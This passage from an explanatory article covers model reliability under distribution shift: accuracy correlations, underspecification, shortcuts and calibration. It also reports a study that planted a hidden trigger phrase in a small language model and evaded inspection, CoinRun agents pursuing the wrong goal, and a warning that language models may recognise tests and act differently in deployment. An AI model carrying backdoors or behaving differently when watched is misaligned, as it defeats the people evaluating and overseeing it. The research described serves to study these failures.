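Suppose a model has an ID error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of ID cases and 28% of OOD cases. The discrepancy is 25 points, so the upper limit on OOD error is 35% plus the allowance for sampling error. If we accept a 1% chance that sampling error alone makes the limit too low, the allowance is about 3 points with 10,000 cases in each set and about 11 points with 1,000.

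The limit holds if the critic makes the model look at least as bad as the true labels would. Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the critic to simple functions of what the network has already computed, and argue that the true labels are unlikely to make the model look worse than the worst such function does. They consider this doubtful for training methods that deliberately remove features distinguishing the old data from the new, because few such features are left for the critic to use.

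They compared their cautious limit with the confidence threshold on 11 image datasets. For models without that kind of training, the threshold's estimates were off by 6.7 points on average. They were too high in 70% of cases, and the overestimates grew as true accuracy fell. The limit held in 98.9% of cases for these models, but was 15 points from the true error on average. For models with that kind of training, it held in only 75% of cases.

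An average error of 6.7 points is fairly large. If a model's true OOD accuracy is 72%, labelling about 30 randomly chosen new cases estimates it with roughly the same average error and no assumption about the shift. With 400 labelled cases, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points. A clinic making a single purchase would usually do better to label some cases. Label-free estimates are more useful when the data change continually, or when each label requires an expensive test or a long wait.

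### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that estimating accuracy on shifted data requires some assumption. Even a tester with perfect knowledge of the familiar data, including its labels, and of the new inputs cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data unless this information also determines P_use(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the input. Anyone who knew those probabilities would know the best possible prediction for every input, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the task itself.

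Suppose half of the X-rays in the training data show a disease, and a classifier labels an X-ray as diseased whenever it has a dark patch. The patch appears in 90% of diseased lungs and 40% of healthy ones, so 65% of the training X-rays have a patch and the classifier is 75% accurate on them. At a new clinic, only 50% of X-rays have a patch.

If the shift is a covariate shift, an X-ray with a patch still shows disease 69% of the time and one without a patch is still healthy 86% of the time, so accuracy is 77%. If it is a label shift, a disease rate of 20% would produce the same share of X-rays with patches, but accuracy would be 66%. The unlabelled X-rays are identical in the two cases, so any method that estimates accuracy correctly in one case will be wrong in the other. If the clinic's radiologists also defined the disease differently, accuracy could be almost anything.

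A method's record on past benchmarks is evidence about shifts like those in the benchmarks. To rely on it for a new shift, a tester needs an independent reason to think that shift is similar, such as knowing that a new clinic uses the same labelling rules and serves patients with the same disease rate.

### Wrong labels can reverse the line

The exceptions so far weaken the link between ID and OOD accuracy, but the link can also reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy when the training data contained both shortcuts and wrong labels, and the models memorised the wrong labels.

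In their first experiment, the team trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. The colour of each digit was a shortcut that partly predicted the label. The team changed some of the labels at random and trained the networks until they fit all the training data, including the wrong labels. In the OOD test, the labels were correct and colour predicted them less well. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

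The second experiment used satellite images in which the geographic region was a shortcut for the label. The team added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and trained more than 400 networks in various configurations. The relationship was reversed among networks that fitted the noisy training data perfectly. With clean labels, it was positive as usual even when networks fitted the data perfectly and the region shortcut was still present. It was also positive, but weaker, when training on noisy labels stopped before the network had memorised them.

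To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use irrelevant details of the example, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features, because the relevant features indicate the right label. Suppose a linear classifier gives a case a score of +1, where any positive score is correct. Through memorisation, the classifier has put a weight of 0.1 on each of k nuisance features, and the shift moves each feature by 0.5 in the harmful direction. The score then falls by 0.05k. With 10 such features it falls to 0.5 and the answer is still correct, but with 30 it falls to −0.5 and the answer is wrong. Before the shift, these features did little damage because they did not consistently push the score down.

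Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. Under certain conditions on the weights, the shift and the scores, the probability that a shift turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of nuisance features the classifier uses. More data can make the problem worse, because at a fixed rate of label noise, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with one relevant feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger noisy training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

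These experiments prove that the reversal can happen, but they give little evidence of how often it does, because a noise probability of 0.5 is very high and the team built the shortcuts into the data on purpose. Still, a developer who trains on labels of doubtful quality should not assume that a gain in ID accuracy will carry over to shifted data, especially if the model fits its training data perfectly.

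### Averages can hide reversals

Even when models with higher ID accuracy do better on a whole OOD test set, they can do worse on much of it. For example, three models with ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% might get 5, 6 and 7 images right on an OOD set of ten. On four of those images they might get 3, 2 and 1 right, and on the other six, 2, 4 and 6. As ID accuracy rises, OOD accuracy then rises from 50% to 70% on the whole set but falls from 75% to 25% on the group of four.

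Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used an algorithm called OODSelect to search standard benchmarks for such groups. They started with hundreds or thousands of varied models trained on the same ID data, and recorded each model's ID accuracy and whether it classified each OOD image correctly. They then fixed a number of images, S, and searched for the S OOD images on which accuracy had the lowest correlation with ID accuracy across models.

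Checking every possible subset would take far too long. OODSelect instead gives each image j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights gradually to minimise

corr(Φ⁻¹(acc_ID), Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD,s)) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)².

Here acc_OOD,s is OOD accuracy under the current weights, and corr is the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 (all points on a falling line) to 1 (all points on a rising line). The second term keeps the total weight close to S.

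The strongest result came from chest X-rays. The team trained 1,800 models on four collections of X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the images, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images (77%), the correlation was negative, reported as −0.60 in one chart and −0.46 in the full table of results. The proportion of normal X-rays was almost the same in the subset as in the full set, but a category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, was more common in the subset (68% against 61%).

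Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, showed a smaller reversal. Across 2,980 models, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on images from a new camera location was 0.89. On a subset of 1,000 of the 6,122 images, it was −0.77. Many photographs in the subset showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras, while the others more often showed an animal in the centre of the frame in daylight, as in the training data.

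The effect was weak in PACS, where models learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and are tested on sketches. Among subsets of at least 100 of the 3,929 images, the lowest correlations were around −0.3, and they rose to zero once subsets reached 750 images. The size of the effect therefore varies widely between benchmarks.

### Did the selection create the effect?

An algorithm that looks for negative correlations might find them in any large dataset by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the images, 20% to tune the procedure and the remaining 20% to compute the correlations they report. If OODSelect had only found chance patterns in the first group, the reversal should have disappeared in the last. Closely related models, such as two sizes of the same network, could still end up in different groups, so the team repeated the chest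 X-ray test with different families of network in the selection and test groups. The correlation weakened, but their conclusion held.

They also compared their subsets with two controls of the same size, one of randomly chosen images and one of the images that models most often got wrong. The table gives the correlations for several subset sizes. For OODSelect, it also gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and is less sensitive to a few extreme models.

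| Dataset and subset size | OODSelect | OODSelect, rank correlation | Random images | Most misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 10,000 | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| Chest X-rays, 50,000 | −0.83 | −0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Chest X-rays, 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Terra Incognita, 1,000 | −0.77 | −0.22 | 0.89 | −0.24 |
| Terra Incognita, 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
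| PACS, 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, so taking fewer images does not by itself reverse it. The comparison with misclassified images is less decisive for small subsets. If every model gets an image wrong, that image can't make weaker models more accurate than stronger ones, so the correlation should be near zero. The comparison is much more informative at 50,000 chest X-rays, where the correlation is 0.80 for the most misclassified images and −0.83 for the selected ones, a difference that difficulty alone can't explain.

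The rank correlations support the chest X-ray result and cast doubt on some of the others. For PACS, the rank correlation is positive, which suggests that a few unusual models produced the negative correlation. The sign also changes for 60,000 tissue images from one hospital in the tumour dataset, where the correlation is −0.62 and the rank correlation is 0.28.

The experiment shows that the chest X-ray set contains a large group of images on which models with higher ID accuracy tend to do worse. It doesn't show how often a hospital would encounter such a group, because even the held-out models were tested on the same images rather than on a fresh sample of patients. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss, since a steady fall from 71% to 70% accuracy could produce a correlation close to −1.

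Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to shortcuts, but differences in labelling could also cause them. The X-ray collections had different annotation guidelines, so a model that follows the training collections' rules more closely would do better on ID data and worse on any images that the fifth collection labels by a different rule. Radiologists would have to relabel a sample of the selected images under one set of rules to separate these explanations.

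### What a strong line means for a benchmark

If a benchmark's average can hide shortcuts, a strong positive correlation between accuracy on familiar and shifted data ("accuracy on the line") is a reason to doubt that the benchmark tests for shortcuts. In *Are domain generalization benchmarks with accuracy on the line misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou, Weng and Koyejo summarise their theoretical analysis as favouring datasets that do not have accuracy on the line.

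A network can be accurate on both familiar and shifted data while relying on a shortcut, such as detecting the chest tube used to treat a collapsed lung. Suppose a network that diagnoses the condition from the lung itself has 80% accuracy at the training hospitals and 76% at the test hospitals, while one that detects the tube has 90% and 85%. Higher accuracy at the training hospitals goes with higher accuracy at the test hospitals, and the tube detector ranks first on the benchmark, although it would miss most untreated patients. A benchmark can reveal this only if it includes enough patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

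One objection is that a feature isn't spurious if it still improves accuracy after the shift. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict average accuracy at similar hospitals, and the line remains a good guide for them. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a correlation can hold on average and still harm the people for whom it fails. For example, historical associations between occupation and gender may be in both the training and the test data, so a system that relies on them will appear to generalise well.

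They recommend running OODSelect on new benchmarks and reporting accuracy on the selected subsets as well as on the whole set. This requires labelled OOD data and hundreds or thousands of trained models, so it is a job for benchmark builders, not a single hospital. The subsets may also be less useful for models with other training histories. Vision-language models, for example, learn from images paired with text. When the team tested them without training them on these tasks, the correlation on the selected chest X-rays was 0.94. They caution against reading this as robustness, because the models' training data may have included both the ID and OOD images, or neither.

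## Why can two equally accurate models deserve different trust?

Two models can reach the same test score by relying on different features. If those features lead to the same answers in the test but different answers in use, only one of the models may deserve trust, and the scores can't show which. The difference can arise by accident in ordinary training, or because someone planted a fault.

### Underspecification

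D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two training runs with the same test accuracy may not be interchangeable, though developers often treat them as if they were. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Test accuracy doesn't distinguish between these models, so which one the pipeline returns depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights.

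Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Its two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate

r = β − 1/D.

Early case counts therefore determine r, but not β and D separately. If r is 0.2 per day, both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 fit the counts. In the first case about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak, and in the second less than 5%. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the forecast depended on the initial value of D used in the fitting procedure.

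They found a similar problem in image classifiers when they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the runs were normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 on pixelated images would typically be about 11 points apart. The correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images was weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so ordinary accuracy was little help in finding the best run. Miller and colleagues fitted their lines to models with a wide range of accuracies, and those lines can't rank models that score within a fraction of a point of each other.

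The size of the effect depends on the shift. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness and 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Yet two runs gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images on average, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same classes.

The seed can also affect how much a model relies on a shortcut. The team produced 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that rated how similar two sentences were. The correlation between each version's ratings and human ratings was between 0.87 and 0.90. To test for gender stereotypes, the team checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the share of women in each profession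 ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

The pneumonia network was different because its training data rewarded it for detecting the hospital, and every run should tend to learn a shortcut that the data reward. In an underspecified pipeline, the data allow a sound solution, but training may not find it. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend stress tests, which check for specific behaviour that the application requires.

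### The separation theorem

The 50 image classifiers had nearly the same test accuracy. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, preprint, August 2026) proves that two models can match exactly on every measure of this kind and still differ greatly in use.

Let P be the distribution of the test data and f(X) the model's output. The theorem covers every measure that depends only on the joint distribution

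L_P(X, Y, f(X)),

meaning how often each combination of input, correct answer and output occurs in the test data. Shakhovska and colleagues call such measures prediction-side certificates. They include accuracy, AUC and calibration error. They also include conformal coverage, which is how often a set of candidate answers contains the correct one.

The theorem contrasts these measures with information about how the model computes its score s_f(x). The sensitivity map, A_f(x) = ∇s_f(x), gives the change in the score for a small change in each input feature. Averaging the sizes of these sensitivities gives a profile φ_f, and the model's explanation fidelity is the cosine similarity between its profile and a reference profile φ_0:

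F(f) = cos(φ_f, φ_0).

A fidelity of 1 means that the model gives the features the same relative importance as the reference does.

The theorem states that for any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and ½, there are two models f and f′, a test distribution P and a deployment distribution P′ such that

- every prediction-side certificate has the same value for f and f′;
- F(f) = 1 but F(f′) ≤ 1 − β;
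- on P′, the accuracy of f′ is at least γ below that of f.

The proof uses a feature v that equals zero in every test case. Model f ignores v, while f′ is the same model with a weight W on v:

s_f′(x) = s_f(x) + W · v(x).

On the test data v(x) = 0, so the two models give every case the same score, and every certificate has the same value for both. But their sensitivities to v differ by W, so a large enough W makes the fidelity of f′ as low as required. For a linear model with weights w, F(f′) = ‖w‖ / √(‖w‖² + W²), which is 0.32 when W is three times ‖w‖. In deployment, v equals 1 in some cases, which raises the score of f′ by W, enough to turn correct answers into wrong ones.

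For example, suppose that models A and B both classify 92% of test X-rays correctly, and that none of these X-rays carries a certain printed marker. In deployment, a new scanner prints the marker on 30% of the images, all from patients with the disease. Model A ignores the marker and stays 92% accurate on both kinds of image. Model B answers "healthy" whenever the marker appears, so it is wrong on all of them:

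accuracy of A = 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 92% = 92%

accuracy of B = 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 0% = 64.4%.

A larger test set from the original source wouldn't help, since A and B would give identical answers on a million unmarked images.

Shakhovska and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data. Both models were 82.4% accurate on the test data and had the same coverage and calibration error. When the team activated the extra feature, the accuracy of f′ fell to 40.9% while f stayed at 82.4%.

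In practice, a feature may be rare in the test data rather than absent. A second theorem covers features whose variance in the test data is at most ε². As ε shrinks to zero, so does the difference between the two models in every prediction-side certificate, but their difference in fidelity remains. In a numerical check with ε up to 0.1, the models' coverage differed by less than half a percentage point and their fidelity by about 0.4.

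If one test image in 1,000 had the marker, model B's test accuracy would be 91.9% instead of 92%, a difference far too small to detect with 10,000 images. But the theorem can't hold for every certificate. However rare the marker was, A would still be 92% accurate on marked images, and B would be 0% accurate. A tester who thought to look separately at the marked images, about ten of the 10,000, would find that B got them all wrong.

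### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that such pairs of models exist, but not that they are common. Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge this and give planted backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's output) as one real example. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the theorem's exact construction. If a feature is zero in every training example, changing its weight doesn't change the training error, so reducing that error doesn't require a large weight.

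Accidents are more likely with shortcuts that do appear in the training data. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied why classifiers rely on shortcuts even when they don't need them. Suppose an animal's shape always shows whether it is a cow or a camel, and the background (grass or sand) matches the animal in 90% of photographs. Code the shape and the background each as +1 or −1, and train a simple linear classifier by gradient descent, starting from zero weights. The first step changes the two weights in proportion to how well each feature predicts the label:

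shape : background = 1 : (2 × 0.9 − 1) = 1 : 0.8.

A cow on sand then scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, still on the correct side of zero. If the background signal were twice as strong as in training, the score would be 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the answer would be wrong. With unlimited training, this classifier would learn to ignore the background, but that doesn't always happen with more realistic data. Nagarajan and colleagues added a colour feature to handwritten digits and reversed its relationship with the label in the test. Even a classifier equivalent to one with unlimited training did worse on the test when the colour had been more predictive in training, although the digits alone were enough to get every answer right.

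A test on deployment data can expose a fault that the original test can't. If 30% of images had the marker, a random sample of 20 would almost certainly include some of them. On average, A would get about 18 of the 20 right and B about 13, so a hospital that labelled 100 of its own images would very probably notice the difference. If only one image in 1,000 had the marker, the hospital would need about 3,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing one. An attacker who planted a trigger could also wait until after testing to use it.

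Inspecting the model itself may reveal the fault earlier, but only if the inspection is reliable. On the theorem's measure of fidelity, f scores 1 because the reference profile comes from f. If the profile came from f′ instead, f′ would score 1 and f, the sound model, would fail. Someone must therefore already know which model is sound to choose the right reference.

In one experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict which messages on Telegram, a messaging service, people would forward most. They poisoned the training data by planting a rare cue in up to 80% of the heavily forwarded messages. Adding the cue to other messages then made the classifier label 88% of them as heavily forwarded, compared with 28% without poisoning. Accuracy on validation data that also contained the cue rose from 73% to 89%, so the poisoned classifier looked better than the original.

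The distance between the model's profile and the reference, 1 − F, rose from 0.10 to 0.18 and was correlated with the attack's success. However, it stayed below 0.20, the limit Shakhovska and colleagues set for certifying an explanation, so the poisoned model would have passed. Unpoisoned models trained on only 300 messages had a distance of 0.33 and would have failed.

The team also planted a trigger phrase in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. When 20% of the training messages in one class contained the phrase, adding it to messages of the other class made the model misclassify 99% of them, compared with 39% for an unpoisoned model. Coverage on clean messages barely changed, and the inspection missed the trigger too. A linear model's weight on a feature is visible even when the feature is absent, but a phrase's influence in a language model depends on the text, and the team had examined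 only texts without the trigger. They present this as a limit of their method. The results for each level of poisoning also come from a single training run. Heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that influenced an output, also need to be checked for reliability.

### Models available only through an interface

Customers of many commercial models can send inputs and receive outputs but can't see the weights. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that, under the theorem's assumptions, nobody can certify such a model against this kind of failure before deployment. They suggest that vendors arrange audits or give outside evaluators access to the model's internals.

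These assumptions are stricter than the situation of most customers. The theorem limits the tester to cases drawn from P, but a customer can usually send any input, including an X-ray with a marker added. If the interface returns a numerical score, the customer can even estimate the sensitivity map without seeing the weights:

sensitivity to feature j ≈ (s(x + h·e_j) − s(x)) / h,

where h is a small number and e_j changes only feature j. For a model with 13 features, 14 queries would be enough to estimate its sensitivity to each feature at a given input, including one that was always zero in the test data.

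The harder problem is knowing which inputs to try. A customer can't test every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word triggers. Testing through an interface can therefore find faults that someone has thought to look for, but it can't rule out others. Access to the weights makes the search easier in some models, though it didn't reveal the trigger in Qwen.

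Customers can run tests like D'Amour and colleagues' test for gender stereotypes, which changes one word and compares the outputs. For protection against faults they can't anticipate, they also have to rely on an audit by someone with deeper access and on monitoring the model in use.

### Shortcuts shared across test sets

A test can also miss a shortcut because the shortcut also works on the test data, as when a network detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, looked for this problem in question-answering models, which pick out the part of a passage that answers a question. They took models trained on SQuAD, a popular dataset for this task, and tested them on five other datasets that researchers use as out-of-distribution (OOD) tests.

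The team also measured how much each model relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut could solve and those that it couldn't, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy:

reliance = (acc_solvable − acc_unsolvable) / acc_solvable.

A model with 88% accuracy on the first group and 66% on the second has a reliance of 25%.

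They then ranked the models by accuracy on each dataset and by average reliance on the shortcuts, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. τ is 1 if two rankings are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. In a separate experiment, they trained a new model on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts.

| Dataset | Agreement between accuracy and shortcut rankings (τ) | Shortcut reliance after training on the dataset |
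|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 (0.87 in a second table) | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 (0.78 in a second table) | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Without ties, a τ of 0.09 means that the two rankings put about 55% of pairs of models in the same order, barely more than chance. For the ordinary SQuAD test, the figure is 85%. Testing on NaturalQuestions or SearchQA was therefore worse than staying with SQuAD for finding the models that relied least on these shortcuts. NewsQA had a high τ overall but was still a poor guide to the best model. Choosing the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that relied 23% more on shortcuts.

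The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on the shortcuts about five times as much as the one trained on SQuAD, so the same shortcuts must be useful in those datasets. A model that had learned them from SQuAD could score well there without understanding the passages better. But shared shortcuts don't fully explain the results, because TriviaQA also shares them and its ranking agreed best with the shortcut ranking. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual formatting of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions makes those tests less informative.

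The study tests a small group of models for only five shortcuts, so a model that ranks well may still rely on one that was not tested. The method also requires someone to identify each shortcut in advance, whereas OODSelect searches for cases where more accurate models do worse.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Agents, which take a series of actions rather than giving a single answer, can keep their skills after a shift but use them for the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a well-known early example from a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is its only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often avoided the obstacles,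 missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

The goals "get the coin" and "go to the end" had led to the same behaviour in training, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. This closely resembles the theorem's pair of models, except that the hidden difference is in the agent's goal.

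To show that an agent has the wrong goal, researchers have to rule out a loss of skill. The CoinRun study therefore separated levels where the agent died or got stuck from those where it missed the coin but reached the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores agents on the unintended goal, which was never part of their training, to check that they can still achieve it.

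Counting coins alone can be misleading, because an agent may collect one that happens to be in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the moved coin 55.50% of the time. An agent with standard training did only 3.63% better, and that advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training can prevent the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. The designers knew to vary the coin's position, but in a complex task it is less obvious which feature to vary. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether researchers can instead predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained. It uses more than 100 training pipelines and over 250 out-of-distribution environments for each.

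Language models can sometimes recognise a test, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that they may then behave differently than they would in deployment. It is unclear how much this matters, because *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are being tested.

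## Does a model's confidence remain informative after a shift?

Most classifiers give a confidence with each answer, usually the probability they assign to it, and a language model can also state its confidence in words. A model that becomes less accurate after a shift could still be safe to use if its confidence showed which answers to check. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because it counts a wrong answer at 51% confidence the same as one at 99%.

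### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, so that 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are right. It discriminates well if its correct answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones. A model can do either without the other. In this example, two models each get eight of ten answers right:

| | Confidence in the 8 correct answers | Confidence in the 2 wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
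|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| Model D | 60% | 50% | 0.42 | 1 | 0.178 |

Model C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the two errors because all ten answers have the same number, and converting that number to another can't separate them. Model D's confidence is far too low, but checking its two least confident answers will catch both errors. With some labelled cases, a developer could also correct D's confidence by converting 60% to a higher figure and 50% to a lower one.

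Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b of the N answers fall in bin b. For D, this is 0.8 × |1 − 0.6| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.5| = 0.42. AUROC is the AUC applied to answers instead of patients: the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half.

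The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome o, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ_i (c_i − o_i)².

(The full version adds up the squared differences for every class, not just the chosen one.) It combines calibration and discrimination:

Brier = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and is 0 for C and 0.16 for D. Reliability is the calibration penalty, so lower is better, and it is 0 for C and 0.178 for D. The two models get similar scores for opposite reasons, so a reader can't tell from a Brier score alone which fault a model has.

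In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the confidence threshold changes. D's risk is 0% at 80% coverage, 11% at 90% and 20% at 100%. C can only abstain at random, so its risk stays at 20% on average however many cases it skips. The excess area under the curve is the area under the model's curve minus the area for a perfect ranking with the same accuracy. Over the ten levels of coverage, it is 0 for D and about 0.17 for C.

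### Calibration on familiar data can fail after a shift

The standard way to correct a classifier's confidence is temperature scaling. The developer divides the network's raw class scores by a single number T before converting them to probabilities, and chooses T on held-out ID data. For example, if there are two classes and one has a raw score 2.2 higher than the other, the network's confidence is 90%, and T = 2 reduces it to 75%. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

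Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether this correction still works after a shift. They compared it with several other methods on images, text and advert-click data. One was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. The image tests used 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. The table gives the ECE for the median corrupted dataset. The figure in brackets is the upper quartile, which a quarter of the datasets exceeded.

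| | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.037 (0.110) |
| ImageNet | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.032 (0.053) |
| Advert clicks | 0.097 (0.135) | 0.113 (0.149) | 0.100 (0.141) |

Temperature scaling still helped on corrupted images, but its benefit shrank as the corruption became stronger. On the click data, it made calibration worse. A single T chosen on familiar data can correct only as much overconfidence as the model shows there, and overconfidence usually grows with the shift.

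Ensembles did best on the images. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, so the larger total size of an ensemble probably doesn't explain its advantage. But no method was good enough in every test. In a test on DNA sequences, Ovadia and colleagues mixed ten kinds of bacteria from the training data with 60 that weren't in it. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were correct.

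### Model rankings change under corruption

The 2019 result concerned ways to correct a network's confidence, but a buyer may instead hope to choose a model that is already well calibrated. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied whether tests on clean images help with that choice. They compared 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one used random filters. The team left each encoder unchanged, trained a simple classifier on its features, and tested the classifier on four datasets with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur.

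On clean images, the satellite encoders and the photograph encoders were almost equal, with average accuracies of 84.7% and 83.9% and ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. At the middle level of cloud, mean accuracy over all 16 encoders fell to 34%, all but one had an ECE above 0.2, and almost all became overconfident.

The rankings of the encoders also changed. Kendall's τ between the rankings on clean images and those at the middle level of cloud was 0.39 for accuracy and 0.07 for ECE. This means the two accuracy rankings put about 70% of encoder pairs in the same order, while the two ECE rankings agreed on about 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Each τ is imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but agreement declined under all three kinds of corruption.

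The calibration rankings at the middle and highest levels of cloud agreed much better, with a τ of 0.72, so a buyer who expects cloudy images would learn more from a test on moderately cloudy images than from one on clean images. Swin-Tiny, the encoder with the best calibration under cloud, was only average under motion blur, so the same test may not help with other image problems.

The satellite encoders had a larger average ECE than the photograph encoders for all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders' features change too little when an image is corrupted, so the confidence of the classifier on top drops little. The evidence for this is a correlation, and the two groups also differ in architecture and size. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had similarly stable features but made the fewest confident errors of this kind.

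Temperature scaling again failed to help. Under the middle level of cloud, the satellite encoders' ECE was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without it. Ensembles of five classifiers helped somewhat. A classifier based on a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

Abstaining on the least confident 10% of images also stopped raising accuracy as the corruption became severe, partly because low accuracy limits the possible gain. When a model is right on only 34% of images, skipping 10% raises its accuracy to only 38% even if every skipped answer was wrong. The excess area under the risk-coverage curve, a more informative measure, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the middle level of cloud and 0.201 at the highest.

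Those figures should be compared with the excess area from a random ranking, which also depends on accuracy. For a large number of answers and an accuracy of a, it is about −a · ln(a). This gives 0.15 at the clean accuracy of 84%, 0.37 at 34%, and 0.28 at 15%, the mean accuracy under the heaviest cloud. A perfect ranking has an excess area of zero. By this rough calculation from averages, the model's excess area was about a quarter of the random value on clean images, half at the middle cloud level and 70% at the highest. Confidence had become much less useful, but it still carried some information about which answers were wrong.

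### Confidence in long chains of reasoning

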